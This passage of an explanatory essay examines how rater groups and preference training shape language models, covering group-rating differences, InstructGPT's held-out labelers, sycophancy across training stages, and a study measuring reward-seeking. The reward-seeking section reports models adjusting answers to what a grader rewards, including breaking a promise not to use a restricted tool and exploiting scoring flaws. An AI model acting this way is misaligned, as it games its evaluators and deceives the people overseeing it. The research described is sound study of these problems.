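|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

GPT-4o-mini marked emotional awareness as present or absent, so a difference of 0.049 means about five more emotionally aware answers in every 100. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, training on everyone's ratings lowered the score by 0.242, about seven times the difference between the women's and men's models. The researchers' choices had larger effects than the raters' sex. Using a binary scale instead of a five-point one made the reduction in toxicity smaller by 0.044, and settling disagreements by majority vote made it smaller by 0.084.

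All three group differences are statistically significant, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.010, but the samples were small. Only 138 participants were Black, and they gave 690 ratings of emotional awareness to answers from a pool of 1,761. With answers assigned at random and an equally small White sample, about two-thirds of the answers that one group rated would have no rating from the other, so the groups mostly judged different answers from the same source.

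All seven models learned from the same two samples, so their agreement doesn't rule out chance differences in who rated what. The study didn't train models on two random halves of a single group, which would have shown how large a difference chance alone produces. The scorer, GPT-4o-mini, is another source of error. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time in a check of 50 answers.

If the differences are real, they show that comparisons alone can pass on a group's judgments, because the raters wrote nothing for the models to imitate. Written examples might pass them on too, since liberals and conservatives might also write answers that differ in emotional awareness, and SFT could then produce a similar gap. The study didn't measure vocabulary or dialect.

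### Raters who had no part in the training

Ouyang and colleagues had earlier found little in InstructGPT that was specific to the people who trained it. They hired a second set of labelers from the same vendors, without giving them the screening test, and had them judge the finished models. These held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did.

The researchers also divided the training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the left-out group, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. Training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Most of what the reward models learned was therefore common to all the labelers.

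But this is better evidence about individual labelers' tastes than about those of the pool. If every group contained a similar mix of nationalities, a taste shared by the whole pool would help a reward model predict the left-out group's preferences as well as the other groups'. The held-out labelers came from the same vendors and may have had the same taste. The comparison with GPT-3 was also easy, since GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions. A rater who slightly disliked InstructGPT's wording would still have chosen the answer that did the task.

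The two studies are compatible because Ali and colleagues separated groups that might disagree and asked them about gender, while InstructGPT's labelers mostly judged everyday tasks. To detect a rater pool's influence, researchers would need to train separate reward models on different pools, such as raters from Lagos and raters from Manila, then compare their scores on the same pairs of answers that are nearly identical except for dialect.

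### Behaviour aimed at the grader

A model trained for high scores can also learn reward-seeking, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines as forming a representation of its grader and adjusting its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor in everyday use. The paper is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

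In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

Seeking reward differs from sharing a grader's habits. If raters like "delve", training can make the word more probable without the model representing the raters. The model would then keep using it even with users who hate it. Rewards may have made "goblin" common in GPT-5 models in the same way. A reward-seeking model would drop a word once it had evidence that the grader disliked it.

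Højmark and colleagues' test depends on this difference. They make two copies of a model and train each on invented articles and textbook passages. One copy learns that graders reward a certain feature of computer code while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the alternative. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of the feature when the grader likes it − rate when the grader dislikes it

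If the first copy uses the feature in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. If a model ignores the grader and uses the feature in 70% of programs out of habit, both copies use it at that rate and the gap is zero. The frequency of a dialect word alone therefore can't show whether a model is reward-seeking. A researcher would have to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether it used the word more or less often.

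The researchers applied the test to checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. Honesty followed the same pattern. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task. Whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended heavily on whether it had learned that graders rewarded honesty or completed tasks. To check the method, the researchers tested a model that others had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. Its average gap on one coding feature was 86 points, versus 33 for the unmodified model.

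Ordinary demonstrations are an unlikely source of this behaviour, because people answering a prompt don't write as if they were guessing a scoring rule. But the experiment provides little evidence about human comparisons, because the o3 run was meant to improve capabilities and the invented documents described automatic graders. SFT can also teach a model to please a grader if its examples show that behaviour. Højmark and colleagues used SFT to make one version of a model sycophantic towards its grader, and their test detected the sycophancy.

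Reward-seeking also isn't a mark left by particular annotators. The behavior of a model that adapts to any grader reflects what it has learned about the current grader, and may reflect nothing about the people who scored its earlier answers.

### Preferences that arrive through SFT

Comparisons can influence a model through SFT as well as through the preference stage. Developers can ask people to pick the best of several answers and then fine-tune the model on those answers, as OpenAI did for text-davinci-002. Rankings also influenced InstructGPT's SFT model, because Ouyang and colleagues chose its final checkpoint using scores from a reward model trained on those rankings.

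Selection of this kind has a weaker effect than DPO. If 1% of answers contain a word and annotators prefer those answers 60% of the time, DPO with a β of 0.1 can raise the word's rate to 37%. If the developers instead keep the winner of every random pair and use SFT on the winners, a model that imitates them perfectly uses the word in only about 1.2% of its answers. Repeating the selection would narrow the difference, since each round multiplies a rare word's rate by about 1.2, and ten rounds would make it about six times as common.

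*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports an experiment with the preference pairs used to train OLMo 3. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the winning answers alone increased sycophantic agreement less than half as much as direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses both the winning and losing answers. Six other methods that used both matched or exceeded DPO's increase. The researchers conclude that the model learned how the winners differed from the losers, rather than a behaviour the winners openly displayed. Removing up to 60,000 examples that a detector had linked to sycophancy made little difference, although the same technique worked for other behaviours.

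This is the best example so far of a trait that passes the test, because the trained model shows more of the trait than it could learn by imitating the preferred text. But the preference data came from models, so the trait isn't evidence about human annotators.

### Agreement before the preference stage

Some agreement with users appears before any preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families and separated two behaviours that are often called sycophancy. The first was deferring to a wrong claim in the prompt, which every base model was already inclined to do. Base models also deferred to some sources more than others, in the same order as the assistants made from them. The second behaviour, giving up a stated answer when the user objected, was largely absent from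 base models but present in every later checkpoint, including those that had been through SFT alone.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares the training stages of SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, and finds that SFT generally adds the most sycophancy. Answers that validate the user's feelings or avoid being direct became much more common at SFT in all three families. In OLMo 3, one measure of sycophancy rose by 8.0 points at SFT, 2.2 at DPO and 11.7 in the final reinforcement learning stage. But on a test of whether models abandon correct answers, the SFT checkpoints scored lower than their base models in all three families.

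These results rule out the idea that sycophancy can come only from comparisons, but they don't show that people write sycophantic demonstrations. OLMo 3's demonstrations came from models that may have learned to agree through comparisons. To find out whether human writing is enough to produce sycophancy, researchers would have to train a base model on demonstrations that people wrote unaided and then test whether it gives in when users object.

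So none of the four candidates is a trait that only the preference stage could produce. Aversions and readers' tastes are still good candidates in a weaker sense, because comparisons can push a model well beyond what its annotators write. The best evidence would be a model that gives long answers or makes unqualified claims even though its human demonstrations were short and cautious, and that did not yet do so after SFT. Group judgments can probably enter through comparisons alone, but the groups' own writing might also carry them. Reward-seeking is the hardest of the four to learn from ordinary human writing, but it also reveals the least about who the annotators were.
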